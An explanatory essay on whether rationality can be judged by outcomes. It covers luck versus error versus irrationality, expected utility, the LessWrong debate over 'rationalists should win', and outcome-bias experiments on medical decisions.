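# Can Rationality Be Judged by Outcomes? Irrationality, Error and Bad Luck

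## Reasoning, goals and outcomes

Rationality is the quality of reasoning and choosing well. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how far a person's results can show whether the person has it. For example, someone might be offered either $1 for certain or a ticket with a 10% chance of $100. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek discusses this choice in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007) for an agent who cares only about money and is neutral about risk. The ticket is the better option for such an agent because it is worth $10 on average (0.1 × $100). But it pays nothing nine times in ten, so most people who take it will end up with less than those who take the dollar.

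So it matters which kind of winning, in the sense of achieving one's goals, a judge has in mind. On the actual draw the ticket-holder will probably get nothing, but the expected gain is $9. Over the long run actual results tend towards expected ones, though more slowly than one might think. A person who takes ten such tickets still has a 35% chance of winning nothing. With a hundred tickets that chance falls to about one in 38,000.

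### Luck, error and irrationality

Now add a second person, who takes the dollar because a horoscope warned against tickets. The statistician Mark Otto, in Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), gives names, partly from poker, to the four ways in which good or bad reasoning can meet a good or bad outcome. Applied to the ticket, they come out like this:

| | The ticket would win | The ticket would lose |
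|---|---|---|
| Takes the ticket after working out its worth | $100: "deserved win" | Nothing: "bad beat" |
| Takes the dollar because of a horoscope | $1, missing $100: "just deserts" | $1, where the ticket paid nothing: "dumb luck" |

The horoscope reader comes out ahead in nine draws out of ten, so anyone who ranked the two people by a single draw would usually put the horoscope reader above the person who did the arithmetic. Otto thinks dumb luck is the most harmful of the four, because people are rewarded before anyone has noticed the flaw in their reasoning, and they then repeat it.

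Verbeek describes two fallacies, inferring a bad decision from a bad outcome and inferring a good decision from a good outcome. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for the habit of rating decisions by their results. An ancient warning against it appears in Herodotus, where a Persian counsellor tells King Xerxes that when chance defeats a good plan "the plan was no less good", and that a bad planner who succeeds has won only "a prize of chance" (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920).

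A ticket-holder who ends up with nothing may have had *bad luck*, which is a poor outcome of a choice whose risks the agent estimated correctly. In this case, the agent knew the chance was 10%, and the ticket lost.

*Error* is a false belief or wrong estimate that the agent reached by handling the available evidence well. Suppose the seller produces records of past draws signed by an auditor, but the records are forged and the true chance of winning is one in 200. The ticket is then worth 50 cents and the dollar was the better choice, but the agent had no way of knowing this.

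*Irrationality* is a fault in the reasoning itself, such as ignoring evidence, believing something because one wants it to be true, or choosing against one's own goals. Suppose a buyer who cares only about money and is neutral about risk reads on a ticket that the chance of winning is one in 200, but buys it anyway because today feels lucky. That buyer is irrational even if the ticket wins $100.

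People use "error" more loosely in everyday speech, and so do many psychologists. In a passage quoted in Sosis and Bishop's *Rationality* (2013), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky count a response as an error of judgment if it gets a known fact wrong or breaks a rule of logic, statistics or arithmetic. These are quite different failings. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* retells the philosopher John Broome's case of Lois, who does not know that the piece of fish in front of her contains salmonella. If she eats it, she has a fact wrong, but her reasoning may be faultless.

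Researchers asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that a person who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test gives a false positive 5% of the time. The question didn't say how often the test catches real cases. If it catches all of them, there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones among 1,000 people, so the answer is one in 51, or about 2%. Sosis and Bishop report that almost half of the respondents said 95%, and only 18% gave the right answer. The respondents who answered wrongly had the correct figure for the disease and misused it, unlike a doctor who makes an error about the world by relying on a wrong figure in a respected journal.

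The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a more mundane example of a slip, in which a shopper forgets to buy soap. The shopper wanted soap and could have bought it, so leaving without it was a mistake by the shopper's own standards, and we don't need to assume a false belief about the shop to explain it. Such a slip is a fault in reasoning and counts as irrational, although the word sounds harsh. Some philosophers resist the label, calling lapses of attention, memory or comprehension "performance errors" and denying that they show any lack of the ability to reason rationally.

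### Goals, evidence and coherence

*Instrumental rationality* is choosing suitable means to one's goals. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no step towards quitting.

In *Rationality*, a set of lecture slides, the logician Eric Pacuit (2010) gives two cases against defining rational action as "doing what works". Bob checks the local news, a weather website and the newspaper, which all forecast a gorgeous day. He leaves without an umbrella and a freak rainstorm soaks him. Charles never looks at forecasts but consults a Ouija board, which that day spells out advice to take an umbrella, and he stays dry. If rational action were simply effective action, Charles would be the rational one.

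One repair is to ask whether the action would have worked if the agent's beliefs had been true. Bob passes this test, but so does Charles if he trusts the board. Pacuit therefore ends with a stricter definition, which requires the agent to "soundly" believe that the action offers the best prospect. Believing soundly requires *epistemic rationality*, which means forming and revising beliefs well in light of one's evidence. Unlike Charles, Bob did this when he compared three forecasts.

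Whether Bob was unlucky or in error depends on whether his belief about the chance of rain was accurate. Suppose he put it at 2%. If it does rain after two in a hundred such forecasts, he had bad luck. If the forecasters were using a faulty instrument and the chance was really 60%, he made an error. He gets equally wet in both cases, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which it was.

An agent choosing under risk needs a way to combine what it wants with what it believes. The usual one is *expected utility*, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ p(o) × u(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent chooses A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the utility u(o) measures how much the agent prefers that outcome to the others.

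For Verbeek's agent, utility is just money, so the ticket has an expected utility of 10 and the dollar 1. A traveller who has lost a wallet and needs exactly $1 for the last bus home might assign 50 units of utility to getting home, 80 to getting home with most of $100 left over, and 0 to a night at the bus station. The ticket then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 80 = 8 and the dollar 50, so the traveller should take the dollar, even though the odds and the sums of money are the same. The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer made the underlying point in a 1728 letter quoted in Scientific American, writing that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it.

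Expected utility is calculated from the agent's own probabilities, so the buyer who trusted the forged records maximised it even though the ticket was worth only 50 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory has rivals, partly because it seems reasonable for some people to be more cautious than it allows.

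*Coherence* is the fit among an agent's beliefs, goals and choices. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give an everyday example of incoherence. A person intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike now. An observer can see that something has gone wrong without knowing anything about the shop, the bike or whether the groceries are worth buying. Circular preferences are also incoherent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no best drink, because for each drink there is another they prefer. Verbeek notes that arguments from success don't apply to such an agent, because those arguments require a best outcome.

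An agent can be coherent and badly mistaken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman wants a gin and tonic and mixes one from a bottle that she believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Her belief, desire and action are consistent with one another.

An agent can also be coherent and still reason badly. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a person who believes that the Orioles will win today's baseball game because she overestimates the strength of her evidence. None of her beliefs contradicts another, and she is not knowingly defying the evidence. Her mistake is a fault in reasoning, and so a case of irrationality, but it is incoherence only in a very broad sense.

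### Two measures of rationality

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for evaluating judgments: coherence criteria, which test a judgment against logic or another formal model, and correspondence criteria, which test it against events (Dunwoody, 2009, *Introduction to the special issue*). Hammond wanted researchers to accept both equally, but many writers on rationality have treated one as basic.

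The *success view* judges rationality by success, and it underlies the slogan that "rationalists should win". In *Cognitive Success*, Schurz and Hertwig (2019) argue that researchers should assess ways of thinking by their consequences in the world. They object to starting from norms such as consistency, which philosophers usually defend by showing that the norms fit our other intuitions. They argue that this defence is circular, and that circular reasoning can support anything. If one person can trust induction because it has worked in the past, another can trust "counterinduction", the policy of expecting past patterns to reverse, because it has always failed so far and must therefore succeed next time.

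Schurz and Hertwig assess whole strategies rather than single outcomes, such as one draw of a lottery. They consider how accurate a strategy is in the conditions where it applies and how wide those conditions are. A rule of thumb that is always right when it applies, but applies to only one case in fifty, does well on accuracy and poorly on scope.

A bolder version holds that a way of choosing is rational if and only if it succeeds. Verbeek attributes this view to the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen and rejects it, but grants that it looks unproblematic when chance plays no part and the agent makes a single choice, since a procedure that passes over the best available outcome has plainly failed. When chance is involved, expected success has to replace actual success, and expected success depends on whose probabilities are used. The buyer with the forged records did well by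 the buyer's own probabilities but badly by the true odds. The success view is therefore several views, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

On the *coherence view*, an agent is rational to the extent that it reasons coherently from its beliefs and goals. The argument is that an agent controls its reasoning, while everything else that affects the result, such as the draw of the ticket or the salmonella in the fish, depends on the world. Two agents can therefore reason identically from the same beliefs and goals, and one can still end up with $100 and the other with nothing. Since their reasoning was the same, they are equally rational despite their different outcomes.

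Some philosophers hold as a principle that an agent's rationality cannot change unless something in the agent's mind changes. In the standard example, Lois would be no more or less rational if the fish had contained no salmonella and her thoughts had been the same.

Fewer philosophers accept the coherence view as an account of belief. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, now widely reject theories on which rational belief requires only coherence. The orthodox position is that people who fail to respond to their evidence are irrational, even if their beliefs are coherent. Sosis and Bishop note that someone could be nearly sure of being Napoleon and still assign probabilities that obey all the laws of probability. A defender of coherence can extend the term to cover the fit between beliefs and evidence, as some philosophers do,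 or can limit the view to what agents do with the beliefs they already have.

Both views are easiest to apply when the agent's goals and way of choosing stay fixed. A self-revising agent can change its own beliefs, dispositions or rule of choice, so a judge has to decide whether to assess the act, the rule that led to it or the earlier decision to adopt that rule. These may deserve different verdicts. An agent with chosen goals, which it adopts or gives up by its own decision, can also change what counts as success. Even an unchosen change of goals makes success hard to judge. Verbeek borrows from Gauthier the example of Mark, a boy who finds girls unbearable but expects this to change because he sees that slightly older boys don't feel this way. He could prevent the change by enrolling in an all-male boarding school, which he would hate. If he stays at his neighbourhood school and comes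 to enjoy the company of girls, he has failed by the goals he had when he decided but succeeded by his later ones.

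## The slogan "rationalists should win" and its critics

The slogan began with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote "Rational agents should WIN" in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). A year later he founded LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often call themselves rationalists, and most of the argument over the slogan has taken place there.

The post concerns Newcomb's problem, in which many philosophers defend as rational a choice that predictably earns less. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a choice could be reasonable and still predictably lose. He linked this idea to a Hollywood stereotype, in which Star Trek's impulsive Captain Kirk keeps outdoing the logical Mr Spock.

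Yudkowsky's idea of winning included achieving unselfish goals, so someone who cares about other people wins by making them happy. He also ruled out changing the goal to rescue a bad method, for example by deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 because one's favourite way of choosing earns only $1,000.

The post includes a test based on envy. People can be more rational than someone else and still envy that person's genes, since nobody chooses those. But they shouldn't claim to be more rational if they envy only the other person's choice, because they could have made the same one. Yudkowsky applied this to his own preferred method, which uses probability theory and expected utility. He would give it up if the decisions it recommended ever earned systematically less than a rival's. LessWrong's rerun of the essay, which dates the original to 31 January 2008, summarizes this as general advice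 to change any "ritual of cognition" that consistently gives poor results.

In April 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop using the slogan because people were misunderstanding it, and restated it as "rationality is systematized winning". He was worried about people who learn a set of approved reasoning habits, lose again and again, and console themselves that they were reasonable while others got ahead by cheating. In *Whining-Based Communities* (April 2009), he extended this worry to groups that congratulate themselves on their reasonableness and blame an unreasonable society for holding them back. He pointed out that decision theory doesn't require other people to be rational. If they are likely to behave foolishly, a rational agent takes that into account.

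Yudkowsky also cited experiments on "self-handicapping", in which people who expected to fail prepared less, gave their opponents an advantage or took a drug they believed would make them perform worse. They accepted a greater risk of failure so that they would have an excuse if they failed.

In the same post, Yudkowsky makes the much harsher claim that if rationalists can't win, it means "we weren't such good rationalists as we thought". Taken literally, this excludes bad luck and error as explanations for losing. He also advises trying something different next time, which makes more sense after many losses than after one.

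### Four kinds of winning

The slogan's possible meanings are easier to separate in a world that LessWrong commenters invented, where the only way to become rich is to win a lottery. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has a one in a million chance of paying $500,000. Every rich person has bought a ticket, but buyers lose an average of 50 cents per ticket.

| Meaning of "win" | What the slogan then claims | Who does best in the lottery world |
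|---|---|---|
| Actual winning | Rational agents end up with the best results | The few people who hold winning tickets |
| Expected winning | Rational agents choose the option with the best prospects, given their beliefs | People who know the odds and buy nothing |
| Reliable winning | Rational agents come out ahead over many trials | People who buy nothing, since someone who buys a ticket every day for 50 years spends about $18,250 and has a 98% chance of never winning |
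| Not losing predictably | No rival method does foreseeably better because of the choices it recommends | People who buy nothing, since nobody can say in advance which buyer will get rich |

Most of the early critics attacked the claim about actual winning. Yudkowsky had invited this in the 2008 post, where he warned readers against calling anyone the winner except the agent "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". In the lottery world, that agent is a ticket buyer. The word "systematized" fits reliable winning better than actual winning, and the envy test is closest to the last row of the table.

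Commenters on the April 2009 post objected that rational agents maximise expected rather than actual performance, so they can lose if the environment is hostile or their past experience is a poor guide to the future. The reply was that people use this argument to defend failed plans by insisting that their expected performance was great.

One commenter answered with the example of a failed trading company. Its owners may say they expected to do well, but perhaps they never had good grounds for that expectation. The failure is a reason to re-examine how they formed it. This applies Pacuit's requirement of sound belief to expected performance.

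Another exchange shows why this condition matters. An agent that wanted only a high expected payout could get one by fooling itself. A person with a ticket in the lottery above could come to believe that the chance of winning was one in a thousand, which would raise the expected payout from 50 cents to $500 without making the person any richer. Agents want actual money and use expectations to choose because they can't see the future, so they have no reason to distort those expectations.

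One reader also noticed that the "should" in "rationalists should win" can express a duty, as in "people should be nice to each other", or an entitlement, as in "you should be nice to me". Someone who reads it as an entitlement will conclude that the world owes rationalists success, which is nearly the attitude Yudkowsky wanted to prevent.

A more modest wording from the 2009 discussion was that rationalists should not systematically lose. This is harder to attack, but one commenter imagined a being that gives a million dollars only to irrational people. Yudkowsky's distinction between envying choices and envying other things helps answer this objection. The being rewards a way of thinking, whatever choice it leads to, so a rational person who misses the money has no better choice to envy. The main remaining opponents of the modest wording are the philosophers who defend the lower-earning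 choice in Newcomb's problem, although Clifton and DiGiovanni object in *Winning isn't enough* that rational choice also needs principles that winning can't supply.

### A limit on what one can claim

On 26 December 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that he would have chosen more technical words for the slogan if he had thought harder about how the internet picks up phrases and drops their context. He had meant that a person's current winning is a "sanity check on the maximum amount of rational you can claim". He added that people who find themselves saying the winning strategy isn't the most rational one should check both their reasoning and what they mean by their words.

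If how much people win only sets a maximum on how rational they are, it limits only what losers can claim. Defining rationality as winning would go further and make every big winner highly rational, including someone who won the lottery. Someone who walks upright through a doorway six feet high is at most six feet tall but may be much shorter, and if the doorway is ten feet high, we learn almost nothing about their height. Similarly, a person who has won a great deal might be very rational or might have had help from luck, a rich family or good advice.

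The slogan can't be a strict rule. Bob, who checked three forecasts and got soaked anyway, lost that day without reasoning badly. The term "sanity check" suggests that a loss is a reason to re-examine one's reasoning, and how strong a reason depends on how much luck was involved.

Suppose a judge initially thinks someone is equally likely to be a good or a bad reasoner. Good reasoners succeed at a certain task 95% of the time and bad ones 50%. If the person fails, the probability that they are a good reasoner drops from 50% to about 9%, which is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50). If they succeed, it rises only to about 66%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50). Failure is much more informative than success, so how much someone wins roughly sets an upper limit on how good a reasoner the judge should think they are.

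Now suppose the task is founding a company, and good reasoners succeed 12% of the time and bad ones 10%. One failure lowers the probability that the founder reasons well from 50% to 49%, and ten independent failures would lower it only to 44%. A long run of losses is strong evidence of bad reasoning only in activities where good reasoners usually do much better than bad ones. The founder of ten failed companies might therefore fairly reject Yudkowsky's check, but a person who keeps failing at the first task could not.

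### Winning without rationality

Later critics were less interested in luck than in whether winning was a useful aim for people trying to become more rational.

On 11 November 2018, a LessWrong user called "namespace" posted *Rationality Is Not Systematized Winning*, a link to an essay on the blog The Last Rationalist (GreaterWrong, 2018). The essay's main complaint was that nobody can act on "systematized winning" as a definition. It argued that most fields already have their own knowledge of how to succeed, and that this knowledge makes up much of what we call society. The essay gives the example of someone who gets a degree, has four children and earns $120,000 a year by doing what society expects, and who asks what use rationality would be. Telling this person that rationality is whatever wins doesn't help, because they are already winning.

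One reader replied that civilisation can't beat rationality, because a rational agent will follow custom whenever custom is the best guide. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it supports the essay's point. If we credit rationality with every successful habit, including habits people picked up from their parents without thinking, then advice to be rational is no help in deciding what to do differently.

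A second, more substantial reply is that following custom works well if the next fifty years are like the last fifty, but may work badly if, for example, machines take over most jobs. On this view, rationality helps people notice when the usual path has stopped being safe. But another participant, who worked on AI, said that noticing this had not helped much in deciding what to do instead, because the experts' predictions about jobs were still the best available guide, even to someone who had become less sure of them. A third commenter saw the main benefit in avoiding stupid and unnecessary failures, which is the most modest reading of the slogan.

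Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, developed a fuller criticism in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, which was online by February 2024. Arnold accepts that rationalists should win, and that the slogan was a good answer to people who overthink things and call it logic. But he thinks there are many ways to win, such as copying the neighbours and working hard, and where a strategy simply works he would "just call it winning". He reserves the word "rationality" for the narrower skill of finding ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions. He considers this skill most useful where information is scarce and common wisdom isn't good enough, as in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic or in a start-up that has to outdo its competitors.

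His other main point is that people who want to improve at something need to know whether their practice is working, and "am I winning at life?" is a slow and noisy test. For example, if better reasoning raised someone's success rate in important projects from 50% to 55%, it would take about 780 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standards. At one project a month, that would take 65 years. Someone who made ten forecasts a day and improved by the same amount could find out in less than three months.

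A commenter who worked as a trader disagreed with both points. The trader argued that working out whom to copy, and when, is a large part of rationality, so a person who copies the neighbours for good reasons is being rational. The trader also said that people can get quick feedback by choosing fields such as poker or trading. Arnold answered that he had counted the skill of choosing among methods as part of rationality, and had warned only that learning it might not bring benefits in time. The trader's advice about feedback is sound for people who want to play poker or trade, but it doesn't help people who want to do original research, the kind of work Arnold most wanted to train people for.

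Arnold also worried about the slogan's effect on groups. People sometimes argue that a false belief can help someone win. A group's first members, who joined because they cared about truth, may be able to tell when this is so. Those who join later because the group promises success are worse at judging this, and because they reason less clearly, they are also worse at noticing whether they are succeeding.

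*Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous post presented as part of the Last Rationalist series, calls the slogan a mistake about both knowledge and marketing. It compares the slogan to the prosperity gospel, the religious teaching that faith brings wealth. People who join for wealth have good reason to leave when it doesn't come.

The essay also argues against the possibility of winning reliably in competitive activities. When an athlete finds a better way to train, rivals copy it and the advantage disappears, so a performance that would have won an Olympic title in the 1950s wouldn't earn a place in the Games today. Strategies for beating the stock market lose their advantage in the same way. This is a good argument against the idea that anyone could keep winning forever with a fixed method, but a weaker one against the idea that rational people keep adapting, as the athlete would have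 to by looking for the next improvement.

In July 2025 a LessWrong member made the opposite complaint, that the community wasn't trying hard enough to win. Many members want to solve AI alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The member argued that spending three or more years on a PhD was an inefficient way to do this, and that persuading ten people to work on the problem would achieve ten times as much. The member also suggested that Elon Musk might have more capacity to solve it than a leading researcher like Paul Christiano, because Musk can hire as many researchers as he likes.

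Arnold replied that people had already tried this often and that much of it had gone badly. He thought that getting Musk interested in AI had contributed to the creation of OpenAI, which he considered very bad for the world. He had written his earlier essay because people soon begin to seek power and reason poorly when they focus on winning. The July post's measure of winning was the people and money one can bring to a problem, while Arnold's was progress toward a solution. Recruiting ten researchers who make matters worse would count as a win only by the post's measure.

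### Do rationalists succeed?

If studying rationality made people much more successful, we might expect many of those who study it to be successful. The blogger Scott Alexander considered this in *Extreme Rationality* (2009), posted the same month as Yudkowsky's restatement. He asked what the techniques taught on LessWrong and similar sites add to the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He counted money, status, popularity and scientific discovery as benefits, but not clearer thinking for its own sake.

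Alexander found almost no evidence of a large effect. When another member asked people to list what they had gained, only a handful answered, and most of their answers weren't very practical. Even those answers might be too favourable, because people who have spent a long time learning something like to believe that it helped. He also found no unusual number of geniuses among the followers of Alfred Korzybski, who taught an earlier system of clear thinking.

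Alexander guessed, without any measurements, that the correlation between these techniques and success was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in a business like finance. With a correlation of 0.1, if both qualities followed a bell curve, someone in the top half for rationality would have only a 53% chance of being in the top half for success.

Alexander offered several explanations for the weak link. Many people know what they ought to do but lack the willpower to do it, so better decisions don't help them. Most people are also fairly sensible already when their own money is at stake. And practical skill often works without explicit reasoning, so a pool player doesn't improve by studying calculus. Alexander also recorded his own decisions for a few days and found that he hardly ever used the special techniques and didn't consistently follow them when he did. He admitted that the experiment was poorly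 controlled.

A reader objected that many people make predictably bad decisions that better habits could prevent. For instance, some train for years for a well-paid job without looking up the salary or their chances of getting it. This is a reason to expect better habits to help, but it isn't evidence that LessWrong members make such mistakes less often.

Writers kept asking why rationalists weren't winning. Adam Zerner's *Why Don't Rationalists Win?* (2015) mostly offers hopes and impressions, and a post called *No Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?* appeared a week before the Last Rationalist essay of 2018. According to that essay, the community had been publishing much the same essay for a decade.

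In September 2020 the blog Applied Divinity Studies asked where all the successful rationalists were. Its author thought of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, and of Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who directed about $300 million a year in donations. But the author was reluctant to count them, because much of their success came from convincing others that rationalism was important.

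In LessWrong's discussion of the essay, an irritated member listed successes that had nothing to do with recruiting. Rationalists had prepared early for the pandemic, made millions from Bitcoin, founded companies and played the card game Magic: The Gathering at international level. The biggest financial success on the list was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency trading company. In 2022 his exchange, FTX, collapsed with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Anyone who had treated his wealth in 2020 as evidence for rationalism would soon have had to treat his downfall as evidence against it.

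The Magic players illustrate a different problem, which is that people who choose to join the community differ from everyone else to begin with. Another member pointed out that one of the players, Zvi Mowshowitz, had entered the game's hall of fame in 2007, before the community existed, so it can't have made him a good player. Many members are programmers or scientists, who would tend to earn well anyway. But Arnold thinks the promise of help with personal problems attracted people who had such problems. If new members earn 20% less than average and joining raises their income by 10%, they will still earn 12% less than average, and an outsider could easily conclude that joining had done them no good.

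Rationalists also differ in their goals. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on the same essay, one participant said that many rationalists want to be thinkers and writers with original ideas, so it isn't surprising that few of them are rich. Another asked, "winning at what?" Someone who wants to understand the world and comes to understand it has won, but that success won't show up in a list of founders and politicians. A critic could answer that people can say afterwards, with suspicious ease, that they never wanted to be rich. To rule out such after-the-fact claims, people would have to state their goals in advance.

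One participant in the thread did make a testable prediction about superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The participant gave about a 60% chance that more than a quarter of them would report some contact with the rationality community. After seeing poll results, the participant wrote that the prediction had probably been wrong.

A member in the LessWrong discussion imagined a magic button that doubles every rationalist's wealth within five years. Hardly anyone would notice, because the millionaires would still be millionaires and most employees would still be employees. Those who did notice would probably credit luck or hard work. So the lack of famous winners is evidence against rationality having a very large benefit, but it could still have a moderate one. The member believed it does, but admitted to having no solid data. To get such data, someone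 could ask applicants to a rationality course what they wanted from life, admit half at random, and check some years later whether that half had achieved more of it than the rest.

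## A surgeon's sound decision with a bad outcome

In a trial with hundreds of people, most of the good and bad luck would cancel out. But someone judging a single decision has only one result, which may be mostly due to luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, used medical cases to test whether people take this into account.

In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to give up a job he enjoys. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other it fails and the man dies.

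The decision looks sound on these figures. The operation raises the man's life expectancy from ten more years, with pain, to about 13.8 (0.92 × 15), even if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to people who survive the surgery. A man who cared above all about surviving the next few months might reasonably refuse, and Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure after pilot tests to make the decision seem difficult. But the physician knows the same things in both versions, so the decision is equally good or bad in both.

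If the man dies, he and his physician have had bad luck. The physician would have made an error if the 8% figure came from a respected but misleading study and the true risk was 40%. A physician who never looked up the risk would have been irrational, even if the man lived.

### The 1988 experiment

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 0 meant the decision and its opposite were equally good. Their instructions were to judge the quality of the thinking behind each decision. Every student rated both the successful and the failed version of a case, with other cases in between.

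| Who decided to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, heart operation | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, heart operation | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician, liver operation | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient, liver operation | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Across these four pairs and three others about diagnostic tests, the students rated successful decisions 0.70 points higher on average than failed ones. They rated the success higher in 44% of the comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the difference smaller.

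Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, although their ratings were 0.29 to 1.43 points higher for successful decisions.

### A larger replication

Twenty students is a small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare the success with the failure. Everyone had to answer four questions about the case correctly before rating the decision.

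People who read that the operation had succeeded rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average, compared with 0.45 among those who read that it had failed. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The differences were 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients, where a standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. Psychologists usually call a difference above 0.8 large. The corresponding figures from 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two studies' designs differ too much to compare the sizes directly.

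Neither experiment included a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from blaming physicians for deaths and how much from crediting them for successes.

Unlike in the original study, most participants in the replication said that outcomes *should* count, with an average answer above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people leaned toward saying that outcomes should not count. They still rated successful decisions higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

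The ambiguity of the word "decision" may explain part of the disagreement. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) point out that it can refer either to the process of deciding or to the whole event, including its outcome. A diner who enjoys the fish will naturally say that ordering it was a good decision. In their survey of 282 people in Britain and Germany about the choice of London for the 2012 Games, answers about whether the process was fair, open and responsible formed one group, and answers about whether it was a good decision overall formed another.

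Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of thinking, while people in the replication were asked only to evaluate the decision. Someone who counted the outcome as part of the decision could fairly call the operation a bad decision because the man died, but it would still be a mistake to conclude that the physician had reasoned badly.

### Ruling out hidden information

Another possible defence of the participants is that they may have doubted that this patient's risk was only 8%. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the physician overlooked a warning sign that tripled the risk to 24%. After the man dies, the reader should raise that 10% to 25%, which is (0.1 × 0.24) / (0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.08). The death therefore gives this reader a good reason to think less of the physician.

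Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this explanation in a later experiment with 29 students. They told the students that the physician had no further relevant information and never performed the operation, so the result couldn't reflect surgical skill. They also excluded ratings from students who thought outcomes should count. Successful decisions still scored 2.9 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30, and the students also expected the successful physicians to be more competent in future. One participant explained that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

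An earlier experiment on the same scale had found a gap of about five points for physicians' decisions to operate. Some of that gap may have come from guesses about hidden information, but with samples this small, the drop could also be due to chance.

Gambles leave much less room for such guesses. In another experiment, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Baron and Hershey told participants to assume that the roulette wheel was fair and that the man knew no more than they did. On the same 60-point scale, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the safe $200. They rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

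The most striking test used two decks of cards and 111 students from Baron's own course on thinking and decision-making. They imagined another student choosing a deck on behalf of both of them. A red card would win them $20 each, and a black card nothing. One deck had 26 cards of each colour, and the other was a "mystery deck" with unknown proportions of red and black. In two of the four versions, the other student drew from the mystery deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Both cards were red in one of these versions and black in the other.

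The student who lost had made the better choices. If every mix of colours in the mystery deck was equally likely at first, drawing a red card raises the chance that the next card from that deck will be red to about two in three, and drawing a black card lowers it to about one in three. The winner therefore exchanged a two-in-three chance for an even one, while the loser improved a one-in-three chance to an even one. But after reading about the winner, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them again, and one became less willing. After reading about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

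Similar behaviour appears outside the laboratory. Aiyer and colleagues report that *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, so a coach who would try something new after the loss should usually do the same after the win. Aiyer and colleagues also mention research by König-Kersting and colleagues (2021), in which people's trust in financial agents depended on the outcomes of risky investments, although those outcomes were random.

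The effect doesn't appear in every test. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes an attempt to repeat a study in which chance results changed how ethical people thought a decision was. The main planned analysis did not confirm the original finding. The evidence is stronger for ratings of a decision's quality than for ratings of its ethics. Philosophers discuss further questions about blame under the name "moral luck".

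### When a failure is evidence

In ordinary life, someone judging a decision seldom knows everything the decision-maker knew, so it can be sensible to consider the outcome. Baron and Hershey agree, and observe that we don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. In *Hindsight Evidence*, the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin explains why outcomes can be relevant using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The person judging starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

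Suppose surgeons both decide on operations and perform them, and that half are careful and half careless. Careful surgeons succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 60%. In 100 operations by each kind, the careful surgeons will have about 20 failures and the careless ones about 40. Careful surgeons account for a third of the failures, so a single failure lowers the chance that a surgeon was careful from 50% to 33%. A single success would raise it to 57%.

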